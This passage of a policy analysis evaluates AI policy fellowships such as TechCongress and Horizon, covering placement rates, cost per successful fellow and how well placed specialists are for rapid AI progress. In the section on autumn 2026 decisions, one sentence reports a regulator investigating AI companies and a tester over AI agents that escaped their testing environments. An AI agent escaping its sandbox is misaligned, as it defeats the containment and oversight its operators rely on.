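The total of 130 doesn't quite fit the program's other figures. TechCongress started its only congressional class of 2025 in January, yet its total rose from 123 to 130 between the summer and December. In June 2026, after 15 more fellows had started, Khan put the total at "nearly 140", which fits 138 (123 plus 15) better than 145 (130 plus 15). The 130 may be rounded up or may include fellows who worked outside Congress. Using 123 instead hardly changes the rate, since 35 of 123 is 28%.

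The 35 also appears to be a running total of everyone who ever took a staff job. TechCongress describes these people as "serving", but it reached the number by adding five new hires to the earlier 30. All 35 would still be serving only if none of the 30 had since left Congress, which is unlikely over a decade.

### Why the two rates cannot be compared

Think tank jobs affect the comparison most. A Horizon fellow who leaves a Senate office for the Carnegie Endowment counts as a success, but a TechCongress fellow who makes the same move falls into the other 76%, together with anyone who joined a federal agency, a university or an AI company. TechCongress says only that these people went on to careers in the public and private sectors, and its *Our Impact* names dozens of host offices but gives no breakdown of later jobs. By Horizon's standard, TechCongress's mid-2025 rate could therefore be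 anything from 24% to 100%.

The fellows also start in different places. Every TechCongress congressional fellow works in Congress, but many Horizon fellows spend the fellowship outside government. In the first class, which Open Philanthropy ran in 2022 before Horizon took over, ten of the 15 fellows went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. Five of the 15 were biosecurity fellows. Only three AI fellows worked in government: Lisa Einstein at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Max Katz with Senator Heinrich, and Julia Pan with a Senate Commerce subcommittee.

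Later classes may have sent more people into government, but the Washington Examiner counted only 15 Horizon fellows in congressional offices by about autumn 2025, less than a fifth of the 80 or more placements that Horizon reported a few months later. A fellow who starts at a think tank can satisfy Horizon's measure by staying there. Think tank authors sometimes shape a policy more than junior officials do, but readers who see "policy and government" may picture mostly officials.

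Follow-up times differ too. TechCongress has placed people since 2016, so its earliest fellows have had about ten years to get a job in Congress. Horizon's earliest fellows mostly finished in 2023 or later. Horizon's number of former fellows is also small and vague, since "dozens" could mean 30 or 80. With 50 former fellows, each one who leaves policy lowers the rate by two percentage points.

Neither rate shows whether a programme is growing as planned. TechCongress aimed to recruit 20 fellows for 2026 but placed 15. The shortfall could reflect a lack of money, suitable applicants or offices willing to host fellows, and each would need a different remedy.

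### Where two classes went

Following named fellows can show what the totals leave out. This sample covers every member of two classes, because programmes are likely to profile their successful fellows. It includes the 15 fellows of 2022, who have had the longest to build careers, and the 14 congressional fellows listed in TechCongress's *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, the newest class to have finished. Information on their later jobs comes from TechCongress's December 2025 announcement, official biographies and press coverage.

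| Outcome in those sources | 2022 class | 2025 class |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 15 | 14 |
| Worked in government during the fellowship | 5 | 14 |
| Later worked in government | 2 | 5 |
| Reached a senior post | 1 | 0 |
| Left for an AI company | 0 | 0 |
| Left a government post in 2025 after the fellowship | 1 | 0 |
| No later job given | 13 | 9 |

These sources list a later job for only seven of the 29, so the share who went on to work in government could be anywhere from 24% to 100%. The count of zero for AI companies is weak evidence, because TechCongress's announcement covers only people who stayed in Congress. Anyone who left for OpenAI or Google would be among the 22 with no later job listed.

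Only Einstein reached a senior post. She began her fellowship at CISA in 2022, became its senior adviser on AI in 2023 and then its first chief AI officer, according to CISA. That is about as good a result as a donor could hope for from a fellowship. But she resigned in February 2025, and her departure raised questions about the future of AI at the agency, according to Nextgov's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025). Newer federal staff were dismissed en masse that same month, but Einstein was not among them. A later biography, the French-American Foundation's *Lisa Einstein*, describes her as advising research at a Stanford laboratory.

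If Horizon includes the 2022 class, Einstein probably counts towards its 90%, since she took a full-time government job after her fellowship. A single percentage cannot show that the government had the benefit of her work for more than two years and then lost it.

Matt O'Shaughnessy is harder to classify. He spent his fellowship at the Carnegie Endowment and later worked on AI and human rights at the State Department, according to the OECD's undated profile, *Matthew O'Shaughnessy*. Horizon's backers hope for this kind of move from think tank to government. But his State Department title, "AI Policy Fellow", suggests another temporary post, so the move may not count as a conversion.

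The five members of the 2025 class who became congressional staff moved into their jobs more easily. Four stayed with their hosts, and Sandagata moved to another senator's office. Joshua Chavez kept the same portfolio of defence technology, cybersecurity, telecommunications and trade with Representative John McGuire, a Virginia Republican. The House Foreign Affairs Committee hired Rahul Hebbar to continue his work on export controls and took a new fellow on the same subject in 2026.

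In that class, two of the eight fellows with AI in their portfolios became congressional staff by December, compared with three of the other six. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. Some of the eight may also have left for better-paid jobs that their classmates could not get, or for AI work in a federal agency.

TechCongress also lists six "AI Security Fellows" for January 2025, who worked outside Congress and are not in the sample. It places five at the US institute, although it describes one of the five as serving part of the health department. Ben Edelman, a computer scientist, led the institute's agent security team, and Peter Cihon, who had run AI policy at the software company GitHub, led its work on industry partnerships and standards. Figures on what fellows do afterwards don't show that a fellow can hold more responsibility during the fellowship than many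 former fellows do in permanent jobs.

### Would they have entered government anyway?

Fellowship programmes choose people who are already interested in policy and good at the work. Such people are more likely than other technologists to enter government without a fellowship, so even an accurate placement rate of 90% would overstate the programme's effect.

At least five of the 15 fellows in the 2022 class had already worked in or for a federal agency. Joseph Keller had held an AAAS fellowship at the National Science Foundation and then handled government relations for the American Psychological Association. Jess Rogers had worked on arms control at the State Department before her fellowship at the Pentagon's policy office. The fellowship may have helped either of them get a better job, or get one sooner, but neither was new to Washington. Katz, by contrast, was an astrophysicist at Nvidia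 who had been helping the Energy Department use its supercomputers. A job with a senator seems a much less likely next step for him without the fellowship.

Programme staff have little incentive to prefer somebody like Katz. In its January 2026 advert, Horizon gives the core goal of its fellowship and Career Accelerator as maximising "the number of career transitions into technology policy work". The easiest way to raise that number is to admit applicants who were about to make the move anyway. Horizon may well resist this temptation, and its call welcomes people with no policy experience, but resisting does not improve its results on this measure.

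Founders Pledge is the main outside reviewer of Horizon. Every fellow it interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue. This is some evidence of an effect, because fellows know best what else they were considering. But people tend to be generous to a programme that gave them a start, and fellows can't know what other offers they would have received. The review had no comparison group, and Founders Pledge acknowledged that it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

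Research on other public service fellowships offers better evidence. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) followed 2,141 fellows and finalists from four American programmes, none of which specialises in AI: Foster America, Govern For America, the Presidential Management Fellows Program and the Public Rights Project. The finalists had reached the last stage of selection but did not become fellows, because the programme made them no offer or they never got a placement. The data came from public professional profiles and covered up to ten years before each person applied and nine years after.

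It then compared how each group's employment changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. If fellows had always been somewhat keener on government than finalists, that steady difference cancels out. The method assumes that, without the fellowship, both groups' employment would have changed by the same amount.

In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap then narrowed but was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began. Finalists were just as likely to be employed, but more of them worked in universities, consulting, law and private companies. Fellowships therefore seem to change where people work for years afterwards.

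The same study found that 57% of the finalists who narrowly missed a fellowship also worked in government at some point afterwards, though not always soon or for long. A programme that took credit for every former fellow in government would therefore greatly overstate its effect.

The 30-point result has limits too. Finalists whom no host wanted may also struggle with later employers, and difference-in-differences does not correct for this if their weakness shows up only when they look for a job. Some online profiles are also badly out of date. Even so, a comparison with more than 2,000 people is much stronger evidence than anything the AI fellowships have published.

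The result could be too low or too high for AI specialists. They have better-paid alternatives than most people in the study, so fewer of them may enter government unaided, which would make a fellowship matter more. But a rejected Horizon finalist can apply to TechCongress, AAAS or an AI think tank, and offices have been looking for such people since 2023. The study also counts jobs in state and local government, where an AI policy specialist may have fewer openings, and excludes the think tank jobs that Horizon counts. The 30 points are a reasonable starting guess.

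### What one more person in government costs

Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the 15 fellows in the 2022 class, or about $191,000 each. The total includes grants to some host organisations and other costs of running the programme. The cost per successful fellow varies widely depending on the success rate used.

| What counts as success | Rate used | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Any full-time job in policy or government afterwards | 90% (Horizon) | $213,000 |
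| Full-time job in Congress afterwards | 24% (TechCongress) | $784,000 |
| One more person in government the year after, compared with no fellowship | 30 points (Linos and colleagues) | $638,000 |

All three rows assume that $191,000 covers the full cost of a fellow and that the rate, taken from a different group of people, applies to the 2022 class. The TechCongress row also assumes that its fellows cost as much as Open Philanthropy's did, though they may well cost less. The last row relies most on evidence from elsewhere, but it comes closest to what a donor wants to know.

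Fellowships have also become more expensive. For 2027, an ordinary Horizon fellow who needs to move to Washington can receive $153,000 in salary and stipends for a year, excluding Horizon's spending on recruitment, training and its own staff. A senior fellow costs at least $210,000 on the same basis. A second term would add to the cost but might improve the fellow's chance of a permanent job.

These calculations leave out any value from the fellowship year itself, which is too harsh. If a year of a fellow's work is worth the $130,000 salary that Horizon now pays, only about $61,000 of the original cost has to be justified by what comes later, and the cost of one more person in government falls to about $200,000. If the office would have paid far less than $130,000 for the work, the true cost is between $200,000 and the earlier estimate.

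Spending $638,000 on somebody who advises on AI for ten years could be better value than spending $200,000 on somebody who leaves after six months. The cost per person who stays five years would be more informative, but calculating it would require retention figures, which neither Horizon nor TechCongress has included in its published totals.

### A comparison the programmes could run

None of the AI fellowships appears to have published a comparison of its fellows with the applicants it turned down, though the programs already have most of what they would need to make one. Horizon, for example, should know from its selection process which finalists only just missed a place. It could ask applicants for permission to stay in touch, then record what fellows and near-miss finalists were doing after one, three and five years.

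According to its job advert, Horizon already plans to survey participants, fellows, mentors and hiring managers. Including rejected finalists would add little to the cost. The survey should record jobs in Congress, federal agencies, think tanks, AI companies and universities separately, so that readers can apply their own definition of success. It should also record whether a finalist joined another fellowship. Otherwise, a rejected finalist who joined TechCongress would make Horizon look less effective, even though both programmes had helped people like them.

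Programmes could better measure their effect on placement by choosing at random among finalists who are too close to separate. The finalists who were selected and those who weren't would then be alike on average, even in ways that selectors can't see. Staff might dislike leaving anyone's career to chance, but when they have no good reason to prefer one finalist to another, a draw is at least as fair as a guess, and it would not affect the strongest applicants.

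Small classes would limit what such a comparison could detect. With 35 fellows and 35 finalists, a programme would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a 30-percentage-point effect, if about 57% of the finalists entered government without the fellowship. Detecting an effect half that size would require about 120 people in each group, assuming that 70% of finalists and 85% of fellows went into policy. At Horizon's current size, that would take three or four years of classes, or fewer if several programmes pooled their data. TechCongress would have little data to start from, since its *June 2023 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, which also lists earlier classes back to 2016, gives names and host offices but no later jobs.

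Tracking finalists would still not measure the effect on host offices. If a former fellow fills a committee's only AI vacancy, the committee gains only the difference between that fellow and the person it would otherwise have hired. An office that hosted a Horizon fellow might otherwise have found a fellow through AAAS or hired an expert itself.

Horizon could also study this, because most of its fellows receive several offers and so turn some offices down each year. A year later, Horizon could ask those offices whether they had anybody working on AI, and compare their answers with those of the offices its fellows chose.

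## Whether these people are placed for rapid AI progress

If AI progress becomes very fast, people already in government may matter more than plans written beforehand, because the plans will go out of date and nobody will have time to recruit. Backers of fellowships already argue that policy proposals age quickly and political windows close quickly, and this claim extends both points to a period in which AI speeds up its own development. The claim is mostly right, but it supports the existing pipelines less than their backers might hope. In December 2026 the staff of the UK institute were fairly well placed for such a period, but most American fellows were too junior, too far from decision-makers, or due to arrive too late.

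### Why people in post might matter more

The best written defence is MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, although it doesn't compare people with plans directly. It answers a sceptic who thinks we should work on alignment, meaning making AI do what people intend, and leave all other preparation until later. The sceptic argues that if superintelligent AI has the wrong goals and takes over, the other preparation won't have mattered, and that if it does what people want, it can solve the remaining problems better than we could.

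MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some work can wait, such as searching for new drugs by hand, which AI may soon do much faster. But some problems will arrive before AI can help with them, such as a small group using AI to seize power. For others, the chance to act will close early, partly because people take time to learn and to replace. The people still in charge will rely on what they already know, and may not learn fast enough once the change is under way. Terms of office also tend to last years, and finding a successor can take months or longer, so whoever is in post at the start may still be there for the biggest decisions.

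The June 2026 executive order on AI security asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for 30 days before release, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Federal hiring takes 87 days on average. If a test in the first week found something alarming, an agency without a specialist could not, at that pace, hire one before the model came out.

### Reasons to doubt it

The same example shows why it is hard to say whether people or plans matter more. Without the order, the specialist might have no model to test. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend several kinds of advance plan, including agreeing on a trigger that would mark the start of the rapid period, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Without an agreed trigger, each step in AI progress may look too small to justify an emergency response, and even a very able adviser may struggle to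 persuade a minister that the latest step is different from the one before.

Emergencies can also favour whoever has a draft ready. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act quickly partly because Justice Department officials had wanted many of its powers for years and already had proposals for them.

Speed also makes bad advice more dangerous, because a hurried briefing to a senator may get no second opinion, let alone the months of criticism that a published plan can receive. Many of the people entering AI policy come from a small field and share its assumptions, so they could all make the same mistake.

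Rapid progress may not come soon, or at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is more likely than not this century and may well begin within a decade, but they argue that much preparation would waste little if it turned out to be unnecessary. That argument is a fair defence of fellowships, since the host office gets a year of useful work either way.

The claim is strongest for unforeseen problems and for plans that take technical judgement to carry out. It is weaker for decisions that governments can anticipate, such as what to do if a model can break into a power grid. In that case, a law that already settles who may delay the model's release could be more useful than another adviser.

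### Four conditions

A specialist can help during rapid AI progress only if they are hired in time, work where officials make the decisions, have enough authority and clearance to take part, and keep the job when the political leadership changes. As of December 2026, the main routes compare as follows.

| Route | In post in time | Near the decisions | Authority and clearance | Survives political change |
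|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships in agencies and think tanks | Current fellows yes; next Horizon class late | In a few cases | Weak, except for some senior or cleared fellows | Uncertain |
| Congressional placements | Yes | Yes for legislation, rarely for emergencies | Depends on the member | Good for a whole class, poor for an individual |
| The US institute | Existing staff only | Increasingly | Access to models, but no legal powers | Poor |
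| The UK institute | Yes | Yes, for British decisions | Access to the prime minister, but no legal powers | Good so far |

### A Horizon applicant and the 2027 forecast

Horizon's 2027 round follows much the same calendar as the previous one, according to the notice from Binghamton University. Someone who applied on the deadline, 30 August 2026, would train part-time from January to March and start work in the summer of 2027, about ten months after applying.

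Two weeks before that deadline, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), of the AI Futures Project, reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts for advanced AI had barely changed. Their group also produced the "AI 2027" scenario. One milestone they forecast is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. On that forecast, the applicant could expect to spend about a year and a half in government before it arrived.

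By 10 November that margin had largely gone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, the independent tester, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, the chance of a speedup this large by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

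They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive, and the results differ by more than a year.

| Method | Predicted date | Where the August applicant would be |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 | In part-time training |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 | Starting work, or a few months into the job |
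| Extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates | Late 2027 | About six months into the job |
| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | Near the end of the first year |

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on any one of these dates. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and warn that it may contain modelling errors. METR's estimate covers one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasting model was badly off within three months and could be wrong again, in either direction. The forecasters also want companies to pause or slow frontier development, which could bias their forecasts.

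But even if Horizon doubts that the milestone will arrive in February 2027, a one-in-four chance that it arrives sometime that year would make a ten-month wait a problem. A fellow who started after the milestone could still be useful, since governments would have plenty left to decide, but they would have missed the first decisions, which may limit the later ones.

Congressional fellowships do better on timing. If the 2027 TechCongress class starts in January, as the 2026 class did, its fellows will be at work about six months after the June deadline and before any of the dates in the table. But AI policy is not one of the class's three focus areas.

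### Which routes could be faster

Horizon's ordinary route takes more than 40 weeks, whereas the Civil Service Commission says the researchers the UK institute wants are normally hired in one week.

The comparison is a little unfair to Horizon. An AI company hires people to do work they already know, while Horizon takes newcomers to policy, trains them and lets them choose among offices. A government also has more reason than a start-up to check whom it lets in. But much of the ten months is waiting, and Horizon could probably shorten the wait without lowering its standards. Fellows could start in April if Horizon matched them with hosts during the training instead of afterwards. Someone who already knows how government works could skip the training and start in January.

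Horizon could also keep a reserve list of people for offices that suddenly need help. It could draw on the growing pool of people its staff and mentors already know through its Career Accelerator, and on the finalists who narrowly miss a place each year. If an office needed help, Horizon could call ten of them that afternoon. The list itself would cost little to keep, but the people on it would need to agree in advance, and Horizon would need to set aside money for their salaries.

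Even the Rapid Response Fellows would have arrived too late to help design the voluntary system for early access to models, though they could help agencies run it. The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design the system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Applications for the fellowship closed on 22 July, and Ogar lists interviews, a work test and reference checks "in the subsequent weeks".

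Federal agencies could use their direct-hire authority for technical staff more often, and the British institute can already skip open competition for some posts. Neither power speeds up security vetting, so the best remedy is to vet people before an emergency. Mahmood's proposed Tech Force Reserve could help if it gave part-time members security clearances and kept them active, so that an agency could bring them in within days. For the US institute, former fellows and academics would be safer recruits to such a reserve than current employees of AI companies.

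### Where the decisions were in autumn 2026

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, days after he met the heads of the largest American AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force and also became the White House's "AI czar". Three other officials help him lead it: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the federal personnel director. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

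The Force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and the public. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure among those the Force will consult. According to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026), the Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, when Horizon's next fellows will be about a third of the way through their training.

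Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out that the Force has no statutory authority or budget. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has no legal power of its own to make a company hand over a model or delay a release. The safety accord that several companies signed with Trump shortly before the announcement doesn't provide that power either, because it has no penalties or timeline.

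The Force's members do have power in their own departments. Ferguson's agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of the system for frontier models. Kupor runs federal hiring policy, so he could do more than any fellowship to get specialists into government quickly. A specialist who wants to influence the Force therefore needs to reach one of these officials, or the aide who briefs them.

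No fellowship appears to have publicly named a former fellow who works for the Force. This is weak evidence that no former fellow works there, because agencies don't have to report borrowed staff centrally and junior aides seldom appear in press coverage. The Force has no budget, so it might welcome a specialist whose salary somebody else pays. But Michael has publicly called effective altruism "dangerous", so he might prefer other candidates to a fellow from a programme that started with money from that movement.

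The known links to other White House offices are stronger. Some participants in Horizon's three-day workshop now work at, or are affiliated with, the White House science office. That office's director, Michael Kratsios, is listed in a charity database as a Horizon board member, and the June order directs agencies to consult him on frontier models. Reuters reported that three US institute officials are due to move to the White House. One could be a former TechCongress fellow, since two fellows led teams at the institute, but the officials' names are not public.

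The pipelines seem to have helped a few people get close to an important office, but a short workshop is weak evidence that they supplied the White House with its AI staff.

Lisa Einstein's career shows that someone can be well placed but leave too early. Her job as CISA's chief AI officer was close to an ideal post for designing the new system for frontier models, but she resigned about 16 months before the June order gave CISA a leading role in it.

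Congressional fellows were close to a different set of decisions, such as whether the defence bill should include new limits on chip exports. Two House committees had TechCongress fellows working on chips or export controls in 2026. Members bargain over this kind of text for months, so a fellow has time to be useful. But if a model turned out to be dangerous a week before release, the first calls would probably go to the White House, the NSA and the company.

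The UK institute is very well placed to inform British decisions, as the prime minister's quick response to its November letter showed. But the 17-day loss of access to new American models in September showed that, in a crisis, Britain's best specialists might understand the problem well and still depend on Washington for the model they need to test.

### Authority and clearance

A fellow has almost no authority of their own, and an aide who thinks a bill is dangerous can only try to persuade the member. Horizon's new senior fellows may have more influence, but the first won't start until 2027. The strongest known exception is Ben Edelman, the TechCongress fellow who led a team at the US institute.

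A security clearance may matter as much as rank. The NSA, which decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the June order, generally requires one, and so do several potential hosts for the Rapid Response Fellowship, according to Ogar. A specialist without a clearance could work at the right agency and still be excluded from meetings where officials discuss what a model can do.

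This problem will probably get worse as models improve, because governments will have good reason to classify more of their test results. Congress may be affected first. Committees that handle defence and intelligence have cleared staff, but an ordinary member's office has few people cleared to read classified results, and a one-year fellow is unlikely to be one of them.

The two institutes have plenty of technical expertise, and the American one's national security testing brings it close to the classified work, but neither can stop a company from releasing a model. A tester who finds a serious danger has to convince the company or a senior official with power over it. That might take a few weeks of meetings, which might be too long during rapid progress.

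### Surviving a change of leadership

In 2024, TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship* sought experienced technologists to help agencies carry out President Biden's executive order on AI. The call asked for at least seven years' work experience or postgraduate study and planned one-year posts starting in August or September. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a fellow who started on time lost the official reason for the post less than halfway through it.

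The US institute, where most of those fellows went, kept testing models under the new administration after Trump revoked the order. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in his June 2026 order resemble those in the revoked one. The government therefore wanted similar work again about 17 months after the revocation, but by then the fellowships would have ended and the dismissals of early 2025 had removed many of its newest staff.

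The next test comes in January 2027, when Democrats take over the majority in Congress, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). When control of a chamber changes, the party that loses it also loses committee chairs and many committee jobs. A specialist who works for a Republican committee chairman could immediately lose most of their influence, however good their advice, while one who works for the Democratic minority could start helping to write the agenda.

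Fellowships cope fairly well with a change of majority because they place people with both parties. TechCongress splits its classes fairly evenly, so some of its fellows would be with the majority whichever party won. One-year posts also let a programme send its next fellows where they are most useful. But they don't provide continuity, because a fellow who arrives with the new majority will know less about the previous year's negotiations than almost anyone else involved.

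The US institute has coped badly. Its name and director have changed repeatedly, and no law protects its work. The UK institute has a much better record. It began under a Conservative government and survived both Labour's victory in 2024 and Burnham's reorganisation. British civil servants normally stay when ministers change, which is a large advantage over the American system here. But some of the institute's specialists are on fixed terms, so it could still lose them at a bad moment for reasons unrelated to politics.

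### Can people help after they leave?

These four conditions may be too strict, because specialists remain useful after they leave the job. A former fellow still knows which committee handles a subject and who in the NSA returns calls, and their old colleagues can ask them for advice. This may be how fellowships do most of their good in a crisis. It works less well for secret matters, because a former fellow now at Stanford can't read a classified test result.

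Former staff can return, for example through the Rapid Response Fellowship, and someone dismissed in 2025 who once held a clearance would have a head start. But a researcher who lost a federal job without warning and now earns several times as much at an AI company might need a lot of persuading. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many have returned.

Junior staff may gain influence in an emergency, when a senator who has ignored AI for two years needs an explanation within hours. In the smallest offices given work by the June order, even a fairly junior specialist could shape the response. But emergencies also shift decisions to senior officials. Trump filled the Super Intelligence Force with some of the most senior people in his administration, and Burnham got his warning from the institute's directors rather than from a researcher. A junior specialist is most likely to have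 influence if a senior official already knows and trusts them.

The biggest problem for the pipelines would be AI doing the specialists' work. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to develop AI policy advisers and AI tutors for politicians. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI could outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, it could write better memos than the August applicant within months of their first day. It would also be available to every office at once, including the many that have never hosted a fellow.

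Governments may be slow to use AI, though. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse observed that British and American civil servants working on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the most powerful models. They also noted that officials often choose advisers for loyalty, personal acquaintance or shared ideology, and may ignore good advice from an AI if they dislike it. Asking a company's model how strictly to regulate that company also creates a conflict of interest.

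A human specialist could help with all of this by getting secure tools approved, checking the tools' answers and telling a sceptical boss when to believe them. Having earned the boss's trust matters more for that job than knowing the most about AI, so an aide who has worked for the same senator since 2024 may be more useful during rapid AI progress than a better-informed fellow who arrives in the summer of 2027.
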